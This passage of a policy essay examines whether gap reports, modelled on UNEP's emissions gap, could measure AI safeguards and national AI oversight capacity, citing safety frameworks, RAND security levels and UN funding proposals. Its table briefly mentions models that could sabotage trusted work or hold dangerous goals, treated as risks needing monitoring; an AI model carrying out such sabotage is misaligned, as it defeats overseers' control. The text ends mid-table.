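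A more basic limitation is that both assessments rely heavily on what companies write. Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies had made commitments, so a company could raise its score by improving its written policy without changing its practices. The Future of Life Institute also considers safety tests and incidents, but it can't verify most of what companies tell it, and companies publish too little for it to judge their spending on protecting model weights.

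### What capabilities require

Even good safeguards might not be enough for a very capable model. Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, said when it came out that companies had backed away from releasing systems only with safety measures appropriate to their capabilities, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. A gap report could measure how far a model's safeguards fall short of what its capabilities require.

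It is based on a conditional rule that if a model can do a certain thing, its developer must have a certain safeguard. Stelling and colleagues describe this as a pair of indicators. One measures the risk, usually through what the model can do, and the other measures how well the controls work. When the risk indicator passes its threshold, the control indicator must pass one too. Ideally, a developer would derive both thresholds from a stated limit on acceptable risk, but all 12 frameworks scored below 25% for defining one.

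Anthropic built its original policy on such rules, as Anthropic (2026) explains in announcing the February revision. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", and a model that reached a higher level of capability needed a stricter set. The revised policy keeps capability thresholds but sets out two responses to each. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, lists what the company plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do:

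| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve present protections, such as content filters and access controls | A strong argument that neither misuse nor theft makes a catastrophe much more likely |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against governments |
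| Could plausibly sabotage important work it has been trusted with | Publish details of capabilities, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research in key fields | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and test the model's behaviour | Security against governments and company insiders, and evidence that the model has no dangerous goals |

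The difference between the two right-hand columns is a safeguards gap that a developer has written down. Anthropic has also said that its regular risk reports will address any gaps between its present measures and its recommendations for the industry. This is good evidence that someone can estimate what safeguards a capability requires before governments agree on a goal. But it is one company's estimate, and a competitor could choose different thresholds or easier safeguards.

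#### Required and actual security

Protection against theft of AI model weights shows how the comparison could work, because it has a common scale. The American research organisation RAND developed the scale after interviewing 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists (RAND 2024). RAND identified 38 ways of attacking model weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

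A developer at SL1 can keep out only amateurs. SL3 is meant to stop organised cybercriminals and insiders, and SL4 is meant to stop governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes SL5, the top level, as security that could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers.

Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models that pass its thresholds for new weapons or automated research. The best available estimate of actual protection is an informal one from a talk. Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, that a few might have had parts of SL4 in place, and that some were much further behind.

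If those developers had models past the thresholds, a typical developer would be one or two security levels short. That result depends on a personal estimate made in May 2025 by the co-leader of a group working to make SL5 possible, and developers may have improved their security since then. No company publishes its level, but an outside auditor could establish it without revealing details of the defences, and the gap report's publisher would need only the number.

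The levels are also unevenly spaced. Thiergart expected SL5, unlike the lower levels, to require cooperation between the industry and government, and the RAND study concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". Moving from SL4 to SL5 is therefore much harder than moving from SL1 to SL2, so adding up levels across developers would be misleading. A publisher could instead count how many developers are below the level they need.

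RAND's scale does not determine which level a model needs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) adapts the scale to the know-how behind AI systems and calls the new framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Someone else has to set the requirement, and it can change for political reasons. Under Anthropic's recommendations, the necessary security depends on the strongest likely attackers outside a credible system of international rules. If a major cyber power joined such a system, developers might need less protection from that country, and the gap could shrink without any new safeguards.

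#### An invented example

Suppose eight developers take the same capability test, and anyone who scores at least 70 needs a particular safeguard:

| Developer | Test score | Has the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | Yes |
| B | 88 | Yes |
| C | 81 | No |
| D | 76 | Yes |
| E | 71 | No |
| F | 64 | No |
| G | 55 | No |
| H | 40 | No |

Five developers have crossed the threshold, and three of them have the safeguard. The gap is two in five, or 40%. F, G and H also lack the safeguard, but they don't count toward the gap because their models are not capable enough to need it.

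Moving the threshold changes the result, although the developers and their safeguards stay the same:

| Threshold | Developers past it | Without the safeguard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 75 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 70 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 50% |

A publisher who set the threshold at 85 could announce that there was no gap. Lowering the threshold makes the rule stricter, but it can also reduce the percentage. Moving it from 80 to 75 cuts the gap from 33% to 25%, because the calculation then includes D, which has the safeguard. The number of unprotected developers never falls when the threshold becomes stricter, so it is the safer headline figure. The best way to guard against a publisher choosing a convenient threshold is to fix it before seeing the scores and publish the results for nearby thresholds too.

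Developers do move their thresholds. Anthropic's old policy had one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to produce a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. According to Williams and Freund, the February 2026 revision removed this threshold and kept a higher one for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. A developer whose model falls between the two thresholds would therefore no longer count as having crossed one.

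The July version defines the acceleration as at least a doubling of the expected pace of progress, plausibly caused in part by automated research. If a normal year's improvements were equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, the threshold would be about 81 times (9 × 9), because two years' progress would have to fit into one. Outsiders would struggle to check this numerical threshold, since they would need to know how fast the company was progressing and why.

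#### Tests that come late or give no clear answer

The example assumes that test scores are exact. If each score could be wrong by three points, E's true score might be below 70. The gap would be either one in four or two in five, and a publisher could report both figures.

Real tests can be far less certain. Anthropic found that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it couldn't tell whether they had passed them. In biology, the models did well in most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory study, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

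A delay between testing and publication can alone make the published gap out of date. If every developer's score rose by eight points in that time, F would reach 72 and the true gap would be three in six, but the published figure would still be two in five. Companies also use models internally before releasing them. The Future of Life Institute found that some of OpenAI's outside testing ended only after a period of broad internal use, and that no company had run controlled trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model could help people cause harm.

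When a result is unclear, a publisher could assume the developer has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has done this with its own models, adding the safeguards as a precaution. This assumption would, if anything, make the published gap larger, and it would give developers a reason to support better tests. It would also expose them to criticism for lacking a safeguard they might not need, so the publisher should list uncertain cases separately.

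It also matters who runs the tests, because a developer that has to add an expensive safeguard after crossing a threshold has a reason not to announce the crossing. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for changing its policy. If E in the example crossed the threshold but did not announce it, the gap would fall from two in five to one in four.

#### The UN panel's warning

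The most prominent statement that safeguards are falling behind comes from the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members come from all the UN's regions. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026, was that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". The panel also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

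Developers' experience supports the warning. The Future of Life Institute points to Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. Yet the institute's reviewers found that four leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic has also had difficulty with testing, which shows that measurement can fall behind too, so a developer may not know which safeguards its latest model needs.

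The panel found the direction of change, and a gap report would also have to measure the amount. It would need to name the thresholds, establish which developers had crossed them, and check each of those developers' safeguards. The panel's warning is a good reason to attempt this.

### Company promises and government duties

UNEP compares governments' pledges, but most of the promises and safeguards discussed here come from companies. A sceptic could say that adding them up would produce an industry scorecard, which would not show whether governments were doing enough.

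Companies are still the right place to look for safeguards, because they decide how to test, protect and release their models. Governments are starting to turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California requires large frontier developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A law like this makes promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

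A gap report could connect the two by grouping developers by home country. If C and E in the example were based in the same country, its government would be responsible for both unprotected developers. The report could then record whether that government requires the missing safeguard and whether anyone checks. This would show how well each government supervises its country's developers, even if it had never promised to.

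A safeguards gap would apply to very few governments. All nine companies in the AI Safety Index are based in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or France, and most countries have no developer anywhere near the thresholds. Those countries could still be harmed by a stolen or misused model, but the gap would not measure anything they do.

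## The case for measuring a gap in national AI capacity

Unlike a safeguards gap, a capacity gap could cover every country, because each has some computing power, skills and institutions that analysts can compare with a minimum.

Supporters of this approach argue that governments can agree on what countries lack without agreeing on what AI should lead to. Governments with very different tax policies all need people who can audit a company's accounts. Similarly, a government that wants economic growth from AI and one that worries mainly about its dangers both need officials who understand how the systems work.

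Governments have already asked for some of this work. In the Global Digital Compact, they asked the UN Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to fund AI capacity, according to *Objective 5.9*, a UN page that tracks the compact's progress. According to a document from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, its member states asked it for a method of assessing their own readiness for AI. These requests show an interest in measurement, but they did not define how much capacity is enough.

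### Building AI and overseeing it

To build and use AI, a country needs computing power, data, skills and internet connections. To oversee AI, it needs people who can test systems, regulators with legal powers, teams that respond to incidents, and access to the models. Some resources serve both purposes. A good engineer, for example, could work for a start-up or a regulator. But a country can close the gap in its capacity to build and use AI without closing the gap in its capacity to oversee it, or the reverse.

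The United States hosts more of the cloud data centres used for AI than any other country. Yet the government centre that tests AI models, now called CAISSI, receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff were also reporting informally to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. A gap report that counted only money would show the small budget but none of the other problems.

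India is also spending far more on building AI than on overseeing it. Its national AI programme has a budget of about 104 billion rupees, of which 205 million (0.2%) is for safe and trusted AI, according to veda.ng, a personal website that compared government AI institutes in August 2026. The percentage alone doesn't prove neglect, because computer chips cost much more than a team of evaluators. Judging whether 205 million rupees is enough would require knowing how many evaluators India needs.

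A country may also have an institution but not use it. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 83% of members have bodies responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment. These figures come from Boechat (2026), *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, a news article about a November 2026 brief on capacity from the UN's scientific panel on AI.

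A government can hire evaluators more easily than it can buy access to the models they need to test. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. A government could employ 20 excellent evaluators and still need a foreign company's permission for them to test its models. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to have more power. At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, she said that a sale should be conditional on the government being able to cut off the model in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

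Closing the gap in AI use can widen the gap in oversight. If a country's hospitals and courts start using AI, its government has more systems to test and more incidents to handle. A single capacity score could therefore rise while oversight fell further behind, so a gap report should publish the two gaps separately.

### From a minimum to a total

An analyst could calculate either gap in five steps:

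1. Choose the minimum that every country should have.
2. Estimate what that minimum costs in each country.
3. Count what each country already has.
4. Subtract what it has from the minimum. If it has more than the minimum, record a gap of zero.
5. Add up the gaps of all the countries.

Suppose 40 countries each need 20 people who can evaluate AI systems, or 800 in total. If the countries have 300 between them, and none has more than 20, they are 500 short. If each evaluator costs $150,000 a year, including computing, closing the gap would cost $75 million a year.

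The result depends heavily on whether countries can share evaluators and on the chosen minimum:

| Assumption | Needed | Existing | Missing | Annual cost of closing the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each country needs its own 20 | 800 | 300 | 500 | $75 million |
| Every four countries share a team of 40 | 400 | 300 | 100 | $15 million |
| Each country keeps 10, and every four share another 20 | 600 | 300 | 300 | $45 million |
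| The minimum doubles to 40 per country | 1,600 | 300 | 1,300 | $195 million |

Doubling the minimum multiplies the gap by 2.6, because the number of existing evaluators stays the same. Sharing reduces the gap by four fifths without any new hiring.

Countries can share evaluators more easily for some tests than for others. A regional team could check once whether a model helps people write malicious software, and the result would be much the same for all member countries. The team would be less useful for checking how a model behaves in each country's languages. Users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary of the panel's brief by UNIN, a UN innovation network. Tests developed with native speakers can reveal this. The third row of the table is therefore more realistic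 than the second, although the right split between local and shared staff would vary by region.

Recording a gap of zero for countries that have more than they need also affects the total. Suppose two of the 40 countries have 100 evaluators each, ten have 10 each, and the other 28 have none. The total is still 300, but the two leading countries have 160 more than they need. The ten are short of 100 altogether and the 28 are short of 560, so the gap is 660 rather than 500. Subtracting the global total from the global need would give the right answer only if the two leading countries lent their spare evaluators to the others.

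### The UN's minimum and its proposed fund

The most developed official attempt at a minimum is in the Secretary-General's response to governments' request, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It divides countries into five tiers:

| Tier | Typical situation |
|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Very little expertise, unreliable connections and usually no national strategy |
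| 1: AI experimenters | Basic computing in universities or government, and a few early projects |
| 2: AI ready | A national data centre or similar, and a strategy that the government is carrying out |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use of AI in business and public services |
| 4: AI developers | Large computing resources and home-grown foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many applications |

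To move from tier 0 to tier 1, a country needs what the UN calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". This includes skills, computing power, data, models it can adapt, a national strategy and international collaboration. The UN expects the minimum to be of similar size across countries at first, even though their populations and economies differ, so it is suitable as a common benchmark.

The UN did not quantify its minimum for national AI capacity, for example as a number of trained people or an amount of computing power. It also focused mainly on building and using AI. Regulators and lawmakers would learn enough to write sensible rules, but the minimum does not specify testing teams, incident response or access to models.

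The UN proposed a Global Fund for AI to help countries reach this level, with initial commitments of $1–3 billion. The fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. The UN did not say how many countries the group would include or how much each would cost, so the second step of the calculation remains incomplete.

The fund's size is better understood as a fundraising target than as a measured gap, because the amount it implies for each country depends on how many countries share it. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, are landlocked or are small islands. Equal shares would give each country between $11 million and $33 million if all 92 received money, or between $21 million and $63 million if only 48 did. The implied price of the same minimum therefore ranges from $11 million to $63 million per country.

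The UN's review of existing funding shows why analysts should subtract pledges from needs country by country. In early 2025, a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund. The UN found that even if this fund reached all 54 African countries, recent announcements might not cover 48 vulnerable states in other regions. Suppose each of these 102 countries needed $100 million, or $10.2 billion altogether. The fund would be almost six times the total need, but if none of it reached the 48 states outside Africa, they would still be $4.8 billion short.

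The UN also warned that several announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. A gap report could deal with this by counting only money that governments or donors have paid or legally committed, much as UNEP counts a climate policy only once it has legal force. It could list announced money in a separate column.

The fund has made slow progress. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for $3 billion in February 2026, according to GDN Online. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that in July he promised new recommendations soon. In late November the fund was still a proposal. One suggestion for financing it was for technology platforms to voluntarily donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion that way would take $6 trillion to $30 trillion of transactions.

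Governments have been quicker to offer help in kind. The UN is setting up a network of national centres that share training and expertise. Around the time of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 14 countries had nominated centres, including Brazil, China, Kenya and Vietnam, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. By July there were more than 20. If these centres train people from several countries, the cost of reaching the minimum should fall, so a gap report would need to count their help as well as money.

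### Counting computing power

Researchers at Oxford have already done much of the counting for computing power. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, took a census of the "cloud regions" of the largest cloud companies. A cloud region is a cluster of data centres whose computing power customers can rent. They divided the world into three groups:

- The "Compute North" hosts computing suited to developing AI models.
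- The "Compute South" hosts computing better suited to running models that already exist.
- The "Compute Desert" hosts no public cloud computing for AI.

In a later study, the same researchers counted 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had specialised AI chips. Those 132 were in only 33 countries, according to Digitpatrox's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of the countries had chips suited to training models, and the other nine had chips suited only to running them. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions and China had 22, while South Africa, the only African country with any, had four, according to iAfrica.

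If the minimum were one AI cloud region per country, roughly 160 countries would fall short, though few of them may need one. The United Nations thinks the most practical start for countries in the lowest tiers may be a small amount of local computing, plus rented cloud computing. A university in a Compute Desert country can rent chips abroad if it has money, a good connection and permission, so an analyst who counted only local data centres would overstate what the country lacks.

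A local data centre also doesn't guarantee control. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's later study, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, considers who owns a country's data centres as well as how many it has. Foreign companies own all four of South Africa's AI cloud regions. The country would have no gap if the minimum were one region on its territory, but would have one if that region had to be domestically owned. The choice of minimum depends on how much a government values independence, which is a political question.

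The census covers only the public cloud. The OECD also concentrates on the public cloud, partly because there is often no public data on private and government computing clusters. A country with a large government supercomputer could therefore appear to have no computing capacity. The number of cloud regions is also a crude measure, since one region may contain many more chips than another.

Even counts of internet access, which statisticians have kept for decades, can differ. In July 2026, Guterres said a third of humanity was offline. The panel's November brief put the figure at about two billion people, or 24%. The difference is close to 800 million people, so a gap report would have to name the source and year of every count.

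### Readiness assessments

Several organisations assess how prepared countries are for AI, and their work could supply much of the data for measuring a capacity gap. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* covers five dimensions (law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology), each with quantitative and qualitative indicators. A UNESCO official quoted by The Mainstream said that ten countries had completed the assessment and 72 more were working on it. India, which was still doing its assessment then, published it in February 2026. It found that smaller cities had less access to the government's computing schemes, according to Outlook Business, and national totals can hide this kind of shortage.

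The UN Development Programme (UNDP) had completed 26 national assessments by July 2026 and was working on ten more. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) uses them to look for common patterns but does not rank the countries or add up their scores. UNDP treats readiness as a diagnosis of what holds a country back once it has started using AI. This is probably more useful to the government concerned, but it doesn't produce figures that can be added up across countries for a gap report.

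The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index combines indicators of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation into one score for each country. This makes countries easy to compare, but it doesn't show how much of anything a country needs. Good infrastructure can also make up for weak regulation in the score.

A comparison between countries measures a divide, not a capacity gap. Boechat reports that 28.8% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI between April and June 2026, compared with 16.2% in poorer ones. The divide is 12.6 percentage points, but nobody has shown that 28.8% is the right level for either group. If use fell in the richer countries, the divide would narrow without benefiting the poorer ones.

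A common criticism of readiness assessments is that countries can improve their results by producing documents. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. A government could leave the group without a strategy by publishing one, even if it had no budget or staff to carry it out. The United Nations notes that many countries with strategies have no clear plan for implementing them.

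Documents can still be worth counting, because a government may need a strategy before it can hire people or apply for funding. But a gap report should record separately whether the strategy exists, whether it has a budget, and what the money has paid for. An assessor could ask the same questions about a regulator, or ask the regulator for a test it has run in the past year.

### Counting people who can oversee AI

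Government institutes that test AI models are the easiest part of oversight capacity to count. The figures in the table come from veda.ng, except for the British and American budgets, which are based on ABC News figures.

| Institute | Staff | Budget | Can it restrict a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million a year | No |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, with about 40 more planned | €46.5 million to set it up | Yes |
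| US CAISSI | No published figure | $10 million a year | No |
| Japan's AI safety institute | About 23 | No clear figure | No |
| Singapore's AI safety institute | No clear figure | S$10 million a year | No |

The three staff figures add up to about 250, but that total is not a count of evaluators. The British figure covers only technical staff, while the European one covers a whole office with six units, only one of which specialises in safety. The budgets are also hard to combine because the EU's was a one-off sum and the others are annual. A publisher would need to define "evaluator" and ask every government to count in the same way.

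Headcounts also leave out legal powers. Since August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their release and fine their developers. The British institute tests models and publishes results, but it cannot stop a release. If both had 100 evaluators, they would have the same staffing gap but very different amounts of control. The publisher could list powers next to staff numbers, without trying to convert one into the other.

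Funding pledges for these institutes can be hard to trace. Canada pledged C$50 million in 2024, but veda.ng found no clear public record of the spending. In the United States, the administration requested $27 million for the testing centre in the 2027 financial year, and in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Neither step adds to the centre's capacity until Congress provides the money.

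### Who decides what is enough

The main objection to measuring a capacity gap is that someone still has to choose the minimum, and the choice depends on what a country wants from AI. The UN panel's brief describes three routes: using existing systems, adapting openly available models, or building new ones. A country that plans to build its own models needs far more computing power than one that uses existing systems. An analyst who chooses the route therefore partly decides where AI should lead, the question a capacity gap was supposed to avoid.

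Supporters have a good argument for setting a common minimum level of capacity, even if countries choose different routes. The panel says every route will require data, suitable computing power, skills and institutions, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). It also found that data is the easiest of these investments to reuse but attracts the least money. A publisher could base the minimum on these shared needs and leave the rest to each government. The argument is weaker for setting specific amounts, because agreement that every country needs evaluators does not show whether it needs five or 50.

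The minimum can also become outdated. When the EU AI Office gained its new powers, it began recruiting about 40 people, enough to increase its staff by almost a third. More capable models could create a similar need for staff elsewhere. If the minimum in the example doubled to 40 evaluators while countries hired another 200, the gap would grow from 500 to 1,100. Measured against the original minimum, it would fall to 300, provided that no country had more than 20 evaluators. Publishing both figures would separate governments' progress from the change in what they needed. Readers who saw only the larger figure might conclude that governments had done nothing.

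A low total can also reflect low ambition. With a minimum of seven evaluators per country, the 40 countries would need only 280, and there would be no gap if the existing 300 were spread as evenly as possible. Letting governments set their own minimum would make this worse, because a government with no plans to test AI could say it needed no evaluators.

The UN's minimum is low because it is meant to get countries started. Tier 1 countries still have few AI professionals, and their rules are often fragmented. Reaching Tier 1 could also leave most of the demand for AI unmet. A $500 million project to build five data centres in Africa would meet only a fraction of the continent's demand for computing, according to TechRepublic's *Global Divide*.

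Publishing the gap at several levels of ambition would show how much its size depends on the target. In the example, there could be no gap with a target of seven evaluators per country, but there would be a gap of 500 with a target of 20 and 1,300 with a target of 40. The UN's tiers could serve as these targets if someone attached quantities to them. Governments could then argue about which tier to aim for while using the same count of what they already have.

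## Whether a gap can be measured before a goal is agreed

Supporters of reporting a safeguards gap or a capacity gap think analysts can take a benchmark from elsewhere and start measuring before a goal is agreed. A publisher can avoid choosing one level of ambition by reporting a capacity gap at several. A sceptic would say this only confirms the problem, because without an agreed goal no level has more authority than another, and readers can pick whichever suits them.

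Publishers in other fields have tried to measure gaps without an agreed goal. Climate analysts measured the emissions gap before governments had formally adopted a temperature limit, and they still have to interpret the limits that governments later agreed on. UNEP compares climate adaptation needs with adaptation finance, although adaptation has no numerical goal. The World Health Organization (WHO) scores countries' readiness for health emergencies without a target for how many deaths to prevent.

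### Before governments adopted 2°C

In December 2009, the Copenhagen climate summit ended with a political text called the Copenhagen Accord. According to UNEP's *The Emissions Gap Report*, the conference only "took note" of the Accord, which is weaker than adopting it. The Accord's supporters agreed to cut emissions "so as to hold the increase in global temperature below 2 degrees Celsius". They also called for an assessment by 2015 that would consider a limit of 1.5°C.

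UNEP published that report, the first in the series, on 23 November 2010, six days before the next summit opened in Cancún. Governments put the 2°C limit into a formal UN decision at the end of that summit. Climate Action Tracker had been running since 2009.

UNEP started with a number that many governments had endorsed but the UN conference had not adopted. By mid-November 2010, 140 countries had associated themselves with the Accord, and 85 of them had made pledges for 2020.

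UNEP still had to make several choices to turn the 2°C limit into an emissions benchmark. The Accord did not specify the starting point for the 2°C, so UNEP assumed pre-industrial temperatures. It did not specify a probability either, so UNEP focused on pathways with more than a 66% chance of staying below the limit. UNEP also had to judge how fast emissions could fall after 2020, since faster cuts later would allow higher emissions in 2020. It examined 223 pathways from 15 modelling groups and arrived at a benchmark of 44 GtCO2e for 2020, with a range of 39–44.

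The pledges were harder to pin down than the benchmark. Some were conditional, and negotiators had not settled the accounting rules. Under lenient rules, rich countries could claim credit for carbon that their forests would have absorbed anyway, or use surplus emission permits left over from the Kyoto Protocol. UNEP therefore published several gaps:

| What countries do | Emissions in 2020 (GtCO2e) | Gap (GtCO2e) |
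|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 56 | 12 |
| Unconditional pledges, lenient rules | 53 | 9 |
| Unconditional pledges, strict rules | 52 | 8 |
| Conditional pledges, lenient rules | 51 | 7 |
| Conditional pledges, strict rules | 49 | 5 |

In 2010, unclear pledges were a bigger obstacle to measuring the emissions gap than disagreement about acceptable risk. Different interpretations of the pledges could change the gap by 4 GtCO2e. Accepting a 50–66% chance of staying below 2°C, instead of more than 66%, would have changed it by only about 1 GtCO2e.

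Even the dispute between 2°C and 1.5°C made little difference to the benchmark for 2020. UNEP found that a pathway likely to stay below 2°C and one with a lower chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 could have about the same emissions in 2020, though the 1.5°C pathway would need much faster cuts afterwards. UNEP called this finding preliminary because few studies had yet looked at 1.5°C. But it shows how people with different long-term goals can share a benchmark for the next few years.

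UNEP did not need a formal decision on the goal, but it did rely on 2°C, a number that governments had written down. Because 2°C was almost an agreed goal already, the case is only limited evidence that a gap can be measured before a goal is agreed.

UNEP also did not judge whether the pledges were fair or comparable between countries, so it reported a global gap without showing who should close it. It stated that the report was not meant to legitimise the Accord.

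Of the AI gaps, the safeguards gap is closest to this case. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, like the Accord, but they let each developer set its own thresholds. If several dozen governments named one capability threshold and the safeguard it should require, a publisher could measure developers against that standard within a year, without a treaty.

### One goal, several benchmarks

Formal agreement on climate goals did not fix the benchmark used to measure the gap. The Paris Agreement has included both temperature limits since 2015, yet in 2026 UNEP's 1.5°C benchmark for 2035 rose by 9 GtCO2e, making it easier to meet, without any change to the treaty.

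Emissions never followed the old pathways, which modellers produced between 2015 and 2020. Jendrischik (2026) points out in *Emissions Gap Report 2026* that emissions are now almost 80% above the level those pathways required for 2030. The new pathway requires cuts of 5.7% a year instead of 5.0%, but warming still peaks 0.1–0.2°C higher because of the delay.

UNEP's 2026 edition gives a 2035 gap of 16 GtCO2e on the new benchmark and 25 GtCO2e on the old one. Both figures use the same conditional pledges, so the difference of 9 GtCO2e comes entirely from the change of benchmark.

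The 2025 edition used different pledges, and UNEP noted at the time that its figures still included the American one. Full delivery of the conditional pledges would have cut 2035 emissions by 15% from 2019 levels, while the 1.5°C pathway required a 55% cut. Emissions in 2019 were about 57 GtCO2e, so the 40-point difference made the gap about 23 GtCO2e. Without the United States, the pledged cut would have been at most 11%, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*. That would have made the gap about 25 GtCO2e.

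| Edition | Pledges | Benchmark for 2035 | Gap (GtCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Including the US | 1.5°C with little or no overshoot | About 23 |
| 2025 | Excluding the US | 1.5°C with little or no overshoot | About 25 |
| 2025 | Including the US | Rapid cuts from 2025 | About 18 |
| 2026 | Latest | 1.5°C with little or no overshoot | 25 |
| 2026 | Latest | Lowest overshoot of 1.5°C | 16 |
| 2026 | Latest | Below 2°C | 6 |

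The American withdrawal could therefore account for the whole increase in the gap from 23 to 25 GtCO2e, although new pledges and revised data probably had some effect too. The gap grew by about 2 GtCO2e on an unchanged benchmark, but the easier benchmark reduced it by 9, so the headline figure fell by 7. A reader who compared only the headline figures would think governments had made progress when their pledges had become slightly weaker.

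The effect is even larger for 2030. In the 2025 edition, the 2030 gap for 1.5°C was 20 GtCO2e under unconditional pledges and about 18 under conditional ones, according to Mail & Guardian. The percentages in the 2026 edition imply a gap of only 6–8 GtCO2e. A pathway that starts in 2025 has little time to fall by 2030, so its benchmark for that year is much closer to present emissions.

UNEP had already modelled something like the new benchmark a year earlier. The 2025 edition included a scenario in which rapid cuts from 2025 would limit the overshoot to about 0.3°C and reduce emissions by 46% from 2019 levels by 2035. The 2025 gap measured against that scenario was about 18 GtCO2e. Readers could have followed the change of benchmark more easily if UNEP had published this as a second headline figure. In 2026 it did publish the gap of 25 alongside the new one, so a careful reader can separate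 the two effects.

Climate Action Tracker also changed its benchmark in its November 2026 update, replacing "Paris-compatible" pathways with "Paris-aligned" ones. These allow warming to peak at around 1.7°C in the 2040s, but it should be below 1.5°C by 2100, ideally at 1.2–1.3°C. UNEP's pathway has about a 50% chance of returning warming to 1.5°C by then, so the two organisations interpret the Paris Agreement differently.

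The tracker's and UNEP's interpretations require almost the same emissions cuts over the next decade. In the tracker's pathways, emissions fall by around 4% a year until 2030 and then by 7% a year until 2035. Starting in 2025, that is a cut of about 43% by 2035, compared with UNEP's 45%. The tracker's stricter goal for 2100 depends mainly on what happens later, as the 1.5°C goal did in 2010.

Neither organisation thinks it has abandoned the Paris goal. Argus Media quotes UNEP's executive director as saying the goal is still 1.5°C but "must now be approached from above". How to describe the overshoot is sensitive, however. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), Climate Analytics, one of the tracker's parent organisations, criticised a separate UNEP report for hardly mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out.

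An agreed goal thus leaves a lot of room for interpretation. With the same pledges and treaty, the 2035 gap could be 6, 16 or 25 GtCO2e. But the treaty rules out some choices. UNEP could not have adopted a 2.5°C pathway and called it consistent with the Paris Agreement, and critics can check its reasoning against Article 2. Without an agreed text, the publisher of a gap report has to defend its choice of goal as well as its interpretation.

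A similar problem could arise in measuring a safeguards gap when a developer misses a deadline. Suppose a benchmark requires strong security before anyone trains a model of a certain capability, and a developer trains one without it. Improving security afterwards would reduce the danger, but someone may already have stolen the model. The publisher would need a new benchmark for how quickly the developer should catch up. It should also keep reporting the original failure, so that developers can't get an easier benchmark by missing the deadline.

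### A goal without a number

The Paris Agreement's adaptation goal is even less specific than its temperature limits, so UNEP's Adaptation Gap Report uses the estimated cost of adaptation as its benchmark. The *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* used modelled costs to estimate that developing countries will need $310 billion a year in 2035. It also extrapolated from the needs that countries had stated in their NDCs and national adaptation plans, which gave $365 billion, or 18% more. Comparing the two estimates is a useful check on both. Countries that hope for funding have a reason to state high needs, but they may also know about costs that are missing from the models.

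The 2026 edition's figures, as reported by Global Issues, allow two comparisons, one with present finance and one with what governments have pledged:

| | $ billion a year |
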